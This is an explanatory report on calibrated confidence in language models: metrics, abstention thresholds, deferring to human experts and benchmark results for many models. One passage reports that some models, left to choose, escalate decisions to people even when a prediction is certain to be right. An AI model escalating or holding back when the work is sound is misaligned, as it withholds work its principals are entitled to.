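# Calibrated Confidence in Language Models: Its Value to Human Users and to Autonomous Agents

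## What calibrated confidence means and who uses it

A language model has calibrated confidence when the probability it gives of being right matches how often it is right. People hold weather forecasters to the same standard. It should rain on about seven in ten of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. A language model predicts its own success, either in answering a question correctly or in finishing a task.

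The same model can do two jobs. In the first, it is an advisor, meaning that its output goes to a person who then decides what to do. Suppose a woman asks whether a new painkiller is safe with her blood-pressure tablets, and the model's answer is yes, with a 60% chance of being right. That is low for a question about drugs, so she would do well to call a pharmacist before taking anything. If the figure were 99%, she might reasonably skip the call. In both cases, she bases her decision on the figure and whatever else she knows.

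In the second job, the same model works as an agent. It receives a report of a software fault overnight, reads the code, writes a patch and runs the tests without anyone approving each step. It sends its confidence in the patch, 60%, to the harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls. Quite possibly no person ever reads the number. A rule in the harness uses it to determine what happens next, which might be more tests, a second attempt, a halt, or escalation (handing the task to an engineer or a stronger model).

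Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, treat both uses of calibrated confidence as one ability to act on uncertainty. A model talking to a person does this by communicating its uncertainty, while an agent uses its uncertainty as a "control layer" that governs when to search and what to trust. The paper also explains why a model advising a person should often answer even when it is only 60% confident. If the model is calibrated, sixty of a hundred such answers are right. Refusing to give any of them avoids forty errors but loses sixty correct answers, while giving them with a warning keeps those sixty. A coding agent has no such middle option, because it must either apply a patch or not, and a warning attached to the patch helps only if an engineer is there to read it.

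Some people want to develop tools that assist humans ahead of systems that act alone, so that humans keep making the decisions. But both run on the same models. A developer who trains a model to recognise its own errors so that it can help patients more safely has also improved the model that patches software unsupervised. So it matters which use a given ability helps more, and this is hard to judge for calibrated confidence because both uses clearly need it. How accurately does a model's confidence reflect its chance of being right? Which use gains more when that accuracy improves? Would better calibration therefore favour assistance over autonomy, or the reverse?

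### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence here means a number or phrase for how likely the model thinks its answer, or its attempt at a task, is to be correct. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is correct, so about 60% of the answers given with 60% confidence should be right. Calibration has to be judged over many answers, because a single answer given with 60% confidence could be right or wrong even if the model is well calibrated.

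Suppose three models answer the same 100 medical questions and each gets 60 right. Model A states 60% confidence in every answer. Model B states 80% confidence in 50 of its answers, of which 40 are right, and 40% in the other 50, of which 20 are right. Model C sorts its answers into the same two groups as B but states far too much confidence in both, 100% in the more accurate group and 90% in the less accurate one.

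| Model | ECE | Brier score | Calibration term | Refinement term | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (60% always) | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B (80% or 40%) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| C (100% or 90%) | 0.35 | 0.345 | 0.145 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. C's confidence is 20 points too high for half its answers and 50 points too high for the other half, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.35. With real data, the result depends on how wide the evaluator makes the groups. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, scored one signal on one set of questions and got an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen groups and 0.034 with ten.

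Models A and B both get a perfect score of zero on this measure. Model A's 60% is accurate on average, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular answer. The woman with the painkiller sees 60% whether the answer is right or wrong, and the harness gets 60% whether or not a patch works. Model A lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Model B's 60 right and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,200 of them and ties in another 1,000, so AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71. Model C gets the same score because inflating the confidence figures doesn't change their order. *Beyond Calibration*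 (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.50 on mathematics problems when it gave its confidence before solving them, and 0.79 when it gave it afterwards. An agent deciding whether to take on a task would have only the confidence given beforehand.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A right answer at 60% costs (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and a wrong one costs 0.6² = 0.36, so Model A averages 0.24. Lower is better. Unlike ECE, the score cannot be driven to zero by quoting one's overall accuracy every time. As *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts, Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 as a way to keep forecasters honest, and Sanders showed in 1963 that it is the sum of two parts. If c is the confidence a group of answers receives and f is the share of the group that is right, then

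Brier score = average of (c − f)² + average of f(1 − f).

The first part is the calibration term. The second, the refinement term, is the loss that remains after every group has its correct figure, because right and wrong answers still share a group. (Some papers report "resolution" instead: the amount by which refinement beats a constant guess at overall accuracy. It is 0.04 for B and zero for A. Others keep Brier's original scale, which runs to 2 and doubles every value.)

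The split is useful because the two faults need different repairs. Anyone with a log of C's past answers can turn C into B by reading 100% as 80% and 90% as 40%, but no such relabelling will turn A into B. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a stark example in which half the cases have a 90% chance of coming out positive, half have a 10% chance, and the predictor gives 50% to all of them. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. Of that, 0.09 is chance that no predictor working from the same information could remove, and 0.16 comes from giving both kinds of case the same forecast. Recalibrating the output removes none of the 0.16, because the output doesn't distinguish the two kinds. Poor calibration is therefore the easier fault to fix, at least where past outcomes are recorded.

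Real models drift towards A. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised miscalibrated confidence. ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, because the model only changed how often it gave each of a few favourite confidence figures until their average matched its accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues found something similar in small Qwen2.5 models. On 842 questions, they compared the models' written confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers. After recalibration, the written figures had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068) because they stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%. Agreement among samples had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, so a reader who looked only at ECE would have picked the worse signal.

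A good AUROC can also be misleading. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulation with ten answers to each question and an estimator that scores only the question's difficulty, ignoring the answer. The estimator has a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. That would be a decent result for an advisor, since a warning that a question is hard is useful. But an agent choosing among ten patches it has written for one fault would get the same score for each, so the scores would not help it choose.

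Developers publish few calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found no calibration results in any of them, though they acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

### Declining to answer

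Abstention is declining to answer or act, for example by saying "I don't know". In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best threshold for a given penalty for abstaining. It also cites a 2017 image classifier that reduced its error rate to 2% by answering on only 60% of the images, where an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the classifier's top five guesses.

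With a threshold of 50%, Model B answers fifty of the hundred questions and gets ten wrong. Coverage drops from 100% to 50%, and the error rate drops from 40% to 20%. Model B also withholds twenty answers that would have been right, and a model with weaker discrimination would have to withhold more right answers to reduce errors by the same amount. A threshold can't reduce Model A's error rate because Model A gives every answer 60% confidence. It answers every question if the threshold is below 60%, and none if the threshold is above 60%, which leaves the error rate undefined.

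At a threshold of 50%, Model C answers everything and its error rate stays at 40%. At 95%, it does exactly as well as Model B. Sorting answers therefore requires only discrimination. Calibration lets someone choose the threshold from the meaning of the number, without first studying the model's record. An engineer who runs the same agent on thousands of faults can study that record and set the harness accordingly. But the woman with the painkiller sees only one figure. Unless the developer has corrected it before it reaches her, she will take C's 90% at face value, even though such answers are right only 40% of the time.

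### Three places to read confidence from

People read a model's confidence from three sources, which can give different figures for the same answer.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each as it writes. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give about 0.65. This product tends to be low for long answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is about 0.87 here. Token probabilities are one kind of internal signal, a term that also covers confidence computed from a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) or from agreement among repeated samples. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 70%.

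Stated confidence (the literature calls it verbalized confidence) is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, in words or numbers. Users also infer confidence from the model's behaviour, such as hedging, voicing doubt or refusing, whether or not anyone intended it as a signal.

Training partly explains why a model can be well calibrated on one measure of confidence and badly calibrated on another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models fresh from their first training on raw text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and please human raters, damages that calibration even as accuracy improves. The confidence a model states is then sometimes better calibrated than the probabilities it assigns to its answers. But stated confidence is biased too, because the model is judging its own answers.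 In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), some wrong answers drew confidence near zero when they came from the user and up to 60% when they came as the model's own.

The stated figure is also generated text, so it depends on how someone asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for a number from 0 to 100 and then, in a separate prompt, for one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The two barely correlated (0.13). The number was 90 or higher in 87% of cases. The models could then answer or pass, gaining one point for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile above 67% confidence. They still passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. These were small models, and larger ones may well be more consistent.

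Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suspects a deeper cause, which is that token probabilities and stated confidence may measure different things. He had four models, including GPT-4o, answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence before telling them that they could either commit to the answer or withdraw it. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated on a labelled scale. However, stated confidence predicted the later choice to commit or withdraw distinctly better than it predicted correctness. On this reading, a stated 90% expresses readiness to stand by an answer, which overlaps with being right but is not the same thing. Even the link between stated confidence and behaviour is loose. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in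 *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found models that reported doubt but hardly ever declined to answer, even when the prompt set the penalty for an error at a hundred times the gain from a right answer.

Researchers have not settled which source of confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better, and finds that the result can change with the method of comparison even when the answers are identical.

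The two uses also differ in what evidence of the model's confidence is available. The woman with the painkiller has only the text, so she must rely on the model's stated confidence and behaviour. An agent's harness often receives only text as well, since many providers do not expose token probabilities. But it can run the model ten times and count how often the answers agree, which takes about ten times the compute, and an engineer who hosts an open model can read its probabilities and activations directly. A chat service could also use these methods in the background and show its user the result. Where it does not, a finding about stated confidence applies directly to the advisor, but applies to the agent only to the extent that its harness relies on stated confidence.

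## What a probability of being right is worth to a decision-maker

A patient reading a model's answer and a harness that has received a model's patch must both decide whether to act on the output. The model's confidence helps them only if it improves some of those decisions, so its worth is the difference between how the decisions turn out with it and without it.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct action gains one point, a wrong action loses L points and holding back scores nothing. If the chance of being right is p, acting gains p and loses (1 − p)L on average. It beats holding back when p is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

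p > L / (1 + L).

If an error does as much harm as a success does good, L is 1 and acting is worthwhile when p, the probability of being right, is above 50%. The threshold rises to 80% if an error does four times as much harm as a success does good, and to 90% if it does nine times as much. For an agent, p is the chance that the whole task succeeds, however many steps it takes.

L measures both outcomes relative to holding back, so it changes if holding back carries a penalty. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies agents that can pass a decision to a person. In one set-up, the penalty is zero for a correct action, one unit for a hand-over and four for an error. An error is then three units worse than a hand-over and a correct action is one unit better, so L is 3 and the threshold is 75%, rather than the 80% that an L of 4 would give.

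Chow's 1970 work on abstention built on a paper of 1957, in which he derived the rule for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink. Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow put a cost on each outcome, remarking that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. His machine accepts its likeliest reading only if the probability of that reading is at least 1 − t, where

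t = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading).

Setting these losses to 0, −1 and L gives t = 1/(1 + L), and therefore the same threshold as above. The machine sends rejected characters for a second scan or to a human inspector, much as a harness retries or escalates. Chow also showed that, if the probabilities are correct, an operator can calculate the error rate from the share of characters rejected at each threshold, without having to identify any errors. More recently, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating the rule in the instructions for language model tests.

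### A hundred tasks

Suppose a model faces a hundred tasks with L = 4, so the threshold is 80%. It has a 95% chance of succeeding on each of fifty tasks and a 45% chance on each of the other fifty. On average, attempting an easier task is worth 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75 points, and attempting a harder one is worth 0.45 − 4 × 0.55 = −1.75 points.

| Confidence available | Tasks attempted | Expected successes | Expected errors | Score |
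|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the model attempts everything | 100 | 70 | 30 | −50 |
| 70% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% for easier tasks, 45% for harder ones | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| 95% for easier tasks, 85% for harder ones | 100 | 70 | 30 | −50 |

The flat 70% is perfectly calibrated, and it prevents the loss of 50 points, but only because no task is attempted. Anyone who knew the model's overall record could have made that decision without a figure for each task. The gain of 37.5 points comes from telling the two groups apart. Someone who knew in advance exactly which seventy attempts would succeed would score 70, so even this model's confidence yields only about half of the possible gain.

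In the last row, the model still ranks the tasks correctly, but its overconfidence puts the harder ones above the threshold, which eliminates the whole benefit. Underconfidence does less harm here. If the model gave the easier tasks 75%, the decision-maker would attempt nothing and forgo 37.5 points, whereas overconfidence on the harder tasks loses 87.5.

Miscalibration does no harm when the stated confidence and the true probability fall on the same side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with the same threshold of 0.8, where the decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected loss rises with any systematic bias in the confidence. Both results can hold because the effect of a bias depends on how close the tasks lie to the threshold. In the example, no task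 has a true chance between 45% and 80%, so the model could overstate its chances by 30 points without harm. Real tasks are presumably spread more evenly, so some lie close enough to the threshold for a small bias to change the decision.

The value of confidence also depends on the stakes. With L = 1, attempting everything scores 40, and telling the groups apart adds only 5. With L = 19, the threshold is 95%, so the easier tasks only break even and confidence adds nothing. Confidence is most valuable between these extremes, where always acting and always holding back are both poor policies.

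### The same tasks for an agent and for an advisor

Suppose the hundred tasks are software faults. The harness compares the agent's confidence in each patch with the 80% threshold, applies the fifty patches marked 95% and sends the other fifty faults to an engineer. If each hand-over takes engineering time worth 0.2 points, the score falls from 37.5 to 27.5. Including that time also lowers the threshold to 76%, but this doesn't change any decisions here. If the agent instead marked every patch 70%, using it would be worse than switching it off, because the harness would hand over all hundred faults and score −20, while switching the agent off would avoid the hand-overs.

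This assumes that software makes the comparison. A model left to choose may follow some other rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, but didn't tell them the costs. They found that the accuracy at which a model was equally likely to act or escalate ranged from 53% to over 100%. A model with a value over 100% would usually escalate even if the prediction were certain to be right.

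Suppose the hundred tasks are questions from a hundred people like the woman with the painkiller, each of whom can follow the answer or call a pharmacist first. If a call scores zero and everyone applies the rule, their total is 37.5 points. If half of the fifty people who see 45% follow the answer anyway, those twenty-five lose 43.75 points. The total drops to −6.25, so the group would have done better without the model. The group breaks even if about 43% of the people who see 45% follow the answer.

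People can also do better than the rule, because some of them have information the model lacks. Perhaps twenty of the fifty people who see 45% have good reason to think the answer is right. For them it is right 90% of the time, and for the other thirty it is right 15% of the time, so the average is still 45%. If only those twenty go ahead, they add 10 points and the total rises to 47.5. A harness that has only the model's figure cannot gain those 10 points, because it cannot distinguish the twenty cases from the other thirty.

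An advisor that gives a numerical probability also lets people with different stakes act differently on the same answer. If one person has far more to lose from a wrong answer than another, then at the same 85% the first may be right to call the pharmacist and the second right not to. If a model instead withholds answers below some threshold, that threshold applies the same L to everybody.

### Deferring to someone who may do better

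So far, holding back has had the same value whoever takes over. In practice, its value depends on how good the engineer is at fixing the fault. Research on "learning to defer" accounts for this. According to *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), the field grew out of work on abstention with a constant penalty, and Madras and colleagues took the decisive step in 2018 by making the penalty depend on the human expert's decision. When all errors count equally, the best rule according to *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) is to follow whichever of the model and the experts is most likely to be right on the case at hand.

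Suppose the engineer fixes 90% of faults correctly, whatever the fault, with the same gains and losses as the agent. A hand-over is then worth 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.3 points, including the 0.2 deducted for time. The agent should therefore keep a fault only if its own chance of fixing it is above 86%, which raises the total for the hundred faults to 52.5. If the engineer is right 99% of the time, a hand-over is worth 0.75, the same as letting the agent handle one of its easier faults. The right threshold for an agent therefore depends on who is available to take over, and a harness needs an estimate of that person's reliability as well as the model's.

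The option of deferring to an expert may also affect how to train the model. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example with two groups of cases, where the expert is good at the larger group and the classifier is too simple to do well on both. Trained without regard to the expert, the classifier would concentrate on the larger group, where the expert needs no help. It should instead concentrate on the smaller group and defer on the rest. This can make the classifier less accurate on its own but more accurate in combination with the expert.

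### When calibration is not enough for a person

In learning to defer, software decides who handles each case. When a model only gives advice, a person makes the decision and has to combine the model's confidence with her own. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that ordinary calibration may not let her do this well.

If a decision depends only on the model's confidence, as the harness's does, and that confidence is calibrated, the best possible policy is to compare it with the threshold. For a person who also has her own view, a policy is consistent if, whenever she would act at given levels of her own confidence and the model's, she would also act if either were higher. There are provably infinitely many situations in which the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative, yet every consistent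 policy is worse than the best possible one.

We can see how this happens in the hundred questions if we group the people by how sure they were, before seeing the model's figure, that the answer was right.

| Person's own confidence | Model gives 45% | Model gives 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 people, 15% right | 45 people, 100% right |
| High | 20 people, 90% right | 5 people, 50% right |

The model is calibrated, since the columns average 45% and 95%. People's own confidence is also informative, because the answer is right for 82% of those with high confidence and 66% of those with low confidence. The best policy is to follow the answer only in the two cells where it is right 90% or 100% of the time, which scores 55. But confident people would then have to go ahead when the model gives 45% and hold back when it gives 95%, and nobody would do that without a long record to study. A consistent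 person who goes ahead at 45% also goes ahead at 95%, so the five people in the last cell lose 7.5 points and the total falls to 47.5.

The model's figure is right on average across everyone but wrong for people at each level of confidence. These numbers are contrived, and the theorem shows only that such situations exist, not how common they are.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a stronger condition, human-alignment. If the person and the model are both at least as confident in one case as in another, a good outcome must be at least as likely in the first. With perfect alignment, some consistent policy is the best one. If violations are limited to a small amount α, some consistent policy comes within 7α points per task of the best when L = 4. *Human-aligned calibration* is this condition together with ordinary calibration.

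One way to achieve it is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the model separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the table, the model would give confident people 90% or 50%, and unsure people 100% or 15%. Anyone who acted when the figure was above 80% would then make the best decisions, for a total of 55. But the model needs the person's confidence level as an input before it gives its own figure, and the developer needs enough past outcomes at each confidence level to work out the corrections. Once the figure takes account of what the person knows, a program that compared it with the threshold would also score 55, so the person would still have to supply her knowledge but could leave the decision to the program.

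The evidence that alignment matters is suggestive. In existing data on 471 people doing four tasks with advice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that people with advice outperformed the advice alone only at recognising cities from photographs, the task with the best alignment. The tasks also differed in other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution about the result. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes their follow-up experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise the guess after seeing the AI's confidence. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the experimenters varied alignment by biasing which cards each group saw.

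When a participant's first guess was not the best one, the final guess was the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups. However, those groups had also seen different cards. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw the same cards as the worst-aligned group, and multicalibration changed only the AI's figures. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and the rate of best guesses rose by about two percentage points. This supports the direction of the effect that the theory predicts, but the improvement is small given that multicalibration needed data from another 302 participants.

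### How good the number is and how people respond to it

The threshold rule takes p as given. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which it calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the probabilities contain errors, a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and recommends a separate threshold for each class. An engineer with good records could likewise set a separate threshold for each kind of software fault. But only measurement can establish how far a language model's confidence departs from its true chance of success, and on which tasks.

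People's responses are just as hard to predict from the mathematics. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) gave advice that was right about 80% of the time to people who changed their responses in only 35% to 56% of cases, depending on the task. Exaggerating the advice's confidence improved their final answers. The advice was the average response of earlier participants, labelled as AI advice, and Vodrahalli and colleagues say that the method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. Still, the result conflicts with the threshold rule, under which an exaggerated figure can never improve on an accurate one. Exaggeration might help a person who gives advice too little weight, but not a harness that follows the rule.

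## Tests of the confidence that models state

The simplest way to measure how far a model's confidence departs from its true chance of being right is to ask the model how confident it is. A researcher gives it hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, requests a confidence number with each answer, and compares those numbers with whether the answers were correct. For example, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds the same instruction to every four-option question, which is to state confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess.

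Even this procedure's results depend on how refusals are handled and how answers are marked. If a model refuses to answer, ffrench-Constant and colleagues pick an answer at random and record 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse the hardest questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models questions about a folder of financial documents. The marking program rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where the answer key had "$8.4 million". Each such mistake makes a model look more overconfident than it is. When the models had to search the whole folder, they stated confidence of 80 or more for 72% of the answers marked wrong, but that share fell to about 50% after provisional corrections to the marking.

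### The wording and timing of the request

Some researchers ask models for words instead of a number. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten labels, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%), and forbids any reasoning. Ghosh and colleagues found with small models that switching between numbers and labels can change the result a great deal.

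Smaller changes of wording seem to matter much less. *Calibration Is Not Enough* tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, with ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the answer kept its meaning, stated confidence typically varied by one or two points on two sets of factual questions. The researchers then sampled ten answers to each question and compared the stated confidence. Answers with different meanings usually can't all be right, so confidence in them should differ. But the gaps between them were only about three points wider on one question set, and seven on the other, than the gaps between answers that meant the same thing. Confidence that hardly changes with the answer will also hardly change when the instruction is reworded, so steadiness under rewording is weak evidence that the confidence is reliable.

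Asking before the answer and asking after it are really two different questions. *CALIBER* (2026) writes them as

before: P(correct | question)

after: P(correct | question, reasoning, answer).

A model can estimate before answering whether it will solve a problem, or estimate afterwards whether the answer it gave is right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two estimates on 1,800 questions in each of several subjects. Confidence stated afterwards was usually better calibrated and a better guide to which answers were right, but the improvement was modest except in mathematics. This may be because working through a calculation exposes problems that aren't apparent from the question, whereas recalling a fact exposes very little.

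Working through a problem doesn't always improve a model's calibration. In *Beyond Calibration*, answering trivia questions barely improved it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became substantially worse calibrated after attempting logic puzzles. Perhaps a wrong conclusion looks better supported once the model has written an argument for it.

### Early findings

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether their own answers were true, and took the probability a model assigned to the word "True" as its confidence. That same year, Lin and colleagues taught models to express uncertainty in words. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, both papers show that models can express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately.

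Researchers then became more interested in stated confidence, because training on human feedback distorts token probabilities and companies often restrict access to them. In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that larger models trained on human feedback could still state calibrated confidence in words or numbers. Xiong and colleagues found the same year that stated confidence was often too high, although more capable models tended to do better. Later tests largely support both findings.

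### Fifteen models on one test

*Confidence Bench* has 200 questions in four equal groups: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. One of the researchers wrote all the questions, and the team keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. Each model answered every question three times. A human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question.

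The table ranks the results by Brier score. The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, gives the Brier score each model would get if it stated its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
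| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
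| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the most accurate model by six points, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated. The two have the same Brier score after rounding, with Opus ahead before it, because Gemini is right more often but Opus better indicates which of its answers are right. Opus's Brier score is 0.079 better than it would be if Opus stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, about twice Gemini's improvement of 0.040. The volunteer's improvement is 0.103, more than any model's, though one volunteer can't represent people in general.

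The five models at the bottom score worse than 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the calibrated-random baseline. This is the average score for guessing every answer and stating 25% confidence each time. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the guesser is wrong three times in four but states only 25%, and the Brier score penalises such errors lightly. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% would score 0.22, and Claude Opus 4.1 does better. The last column is a fairer standard for whether a model's stated confidence adds information beyond its overall accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matches it, Claude Sonnet 4 falls slightly short, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite falls far short. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they bore little relation to whether it was right.

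Flash-Lite is also one of the newer models in the table, so calibration doesn't improve reliably with each release. Within a generation, though, the larger model generally did better. The best models were somewhat underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they stated 25% confidence but guessed right more often.

### Difficulty and reasoning

A model's average overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven somewhat older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a preregistered analysis plan. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, but most were underconfident on easier science questions.

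Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show this pattern, which is called the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that difficulty lowers accuracy directly, but confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones.

The LifeEval test varies the difficulty of its questions without changing the subject. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a chance of 34% on average, but the true chance was under 10%.

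Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 across five models, compared with 0.150 across six ordinary chat models. Their guesses were hardly more accurate (54.2% against 52.8%), so the difference came almost entirely from the confidence they stated. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, stated about 80% on average, and its overconfidence rose by practically one point for each point of difficulty, because its stated confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question. For reasoning models, the rise was about a sixth of a point. However, the chat group includes small or old models such as Llama 3.1 8B, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

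Small reasoning models can also be badly overconfident. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B and two other small open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated confidence below 50%, and confidence in wrong answers clustered at the same few high values. Even after Qwen3-8B was trained to state calibrated confidence, its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, although its success rate was 39.1% lower.

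It is unclear whether more reasoning improves a given model's calibration. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that longer reasoning induces overconfidence, and suggests that the confidence a model states may reflect the fluency of the reasoning before it. In *Confidence Bench*, however, extra reasoning had little effect on GPT-5's calibration. Its Brier score was better at standard effort than at low effort, but its ECE barely changed, and high effort brought no further gain.

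### Newer models and the choice of task

The newest results vary so much from task to task that a single calibration score for a model means little. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its accuracy by just 0.1 percentage points when it judged whether portraits were real. On Sánchez's financial questions, even with only the relevant documents in the folder, it gave every answer a confidence of 90 or more, with an average of 98.5, but got 82.9% right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated under the same conditions. The answers it rated at 90 or more had an average confidence of 94.5, and 94.8% of them were right. When it had to search the full folder, the figures were 93.5 and 88.9%. Sánchez used only 41 questions, and the strict marking probably exaggerates the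 gaps.

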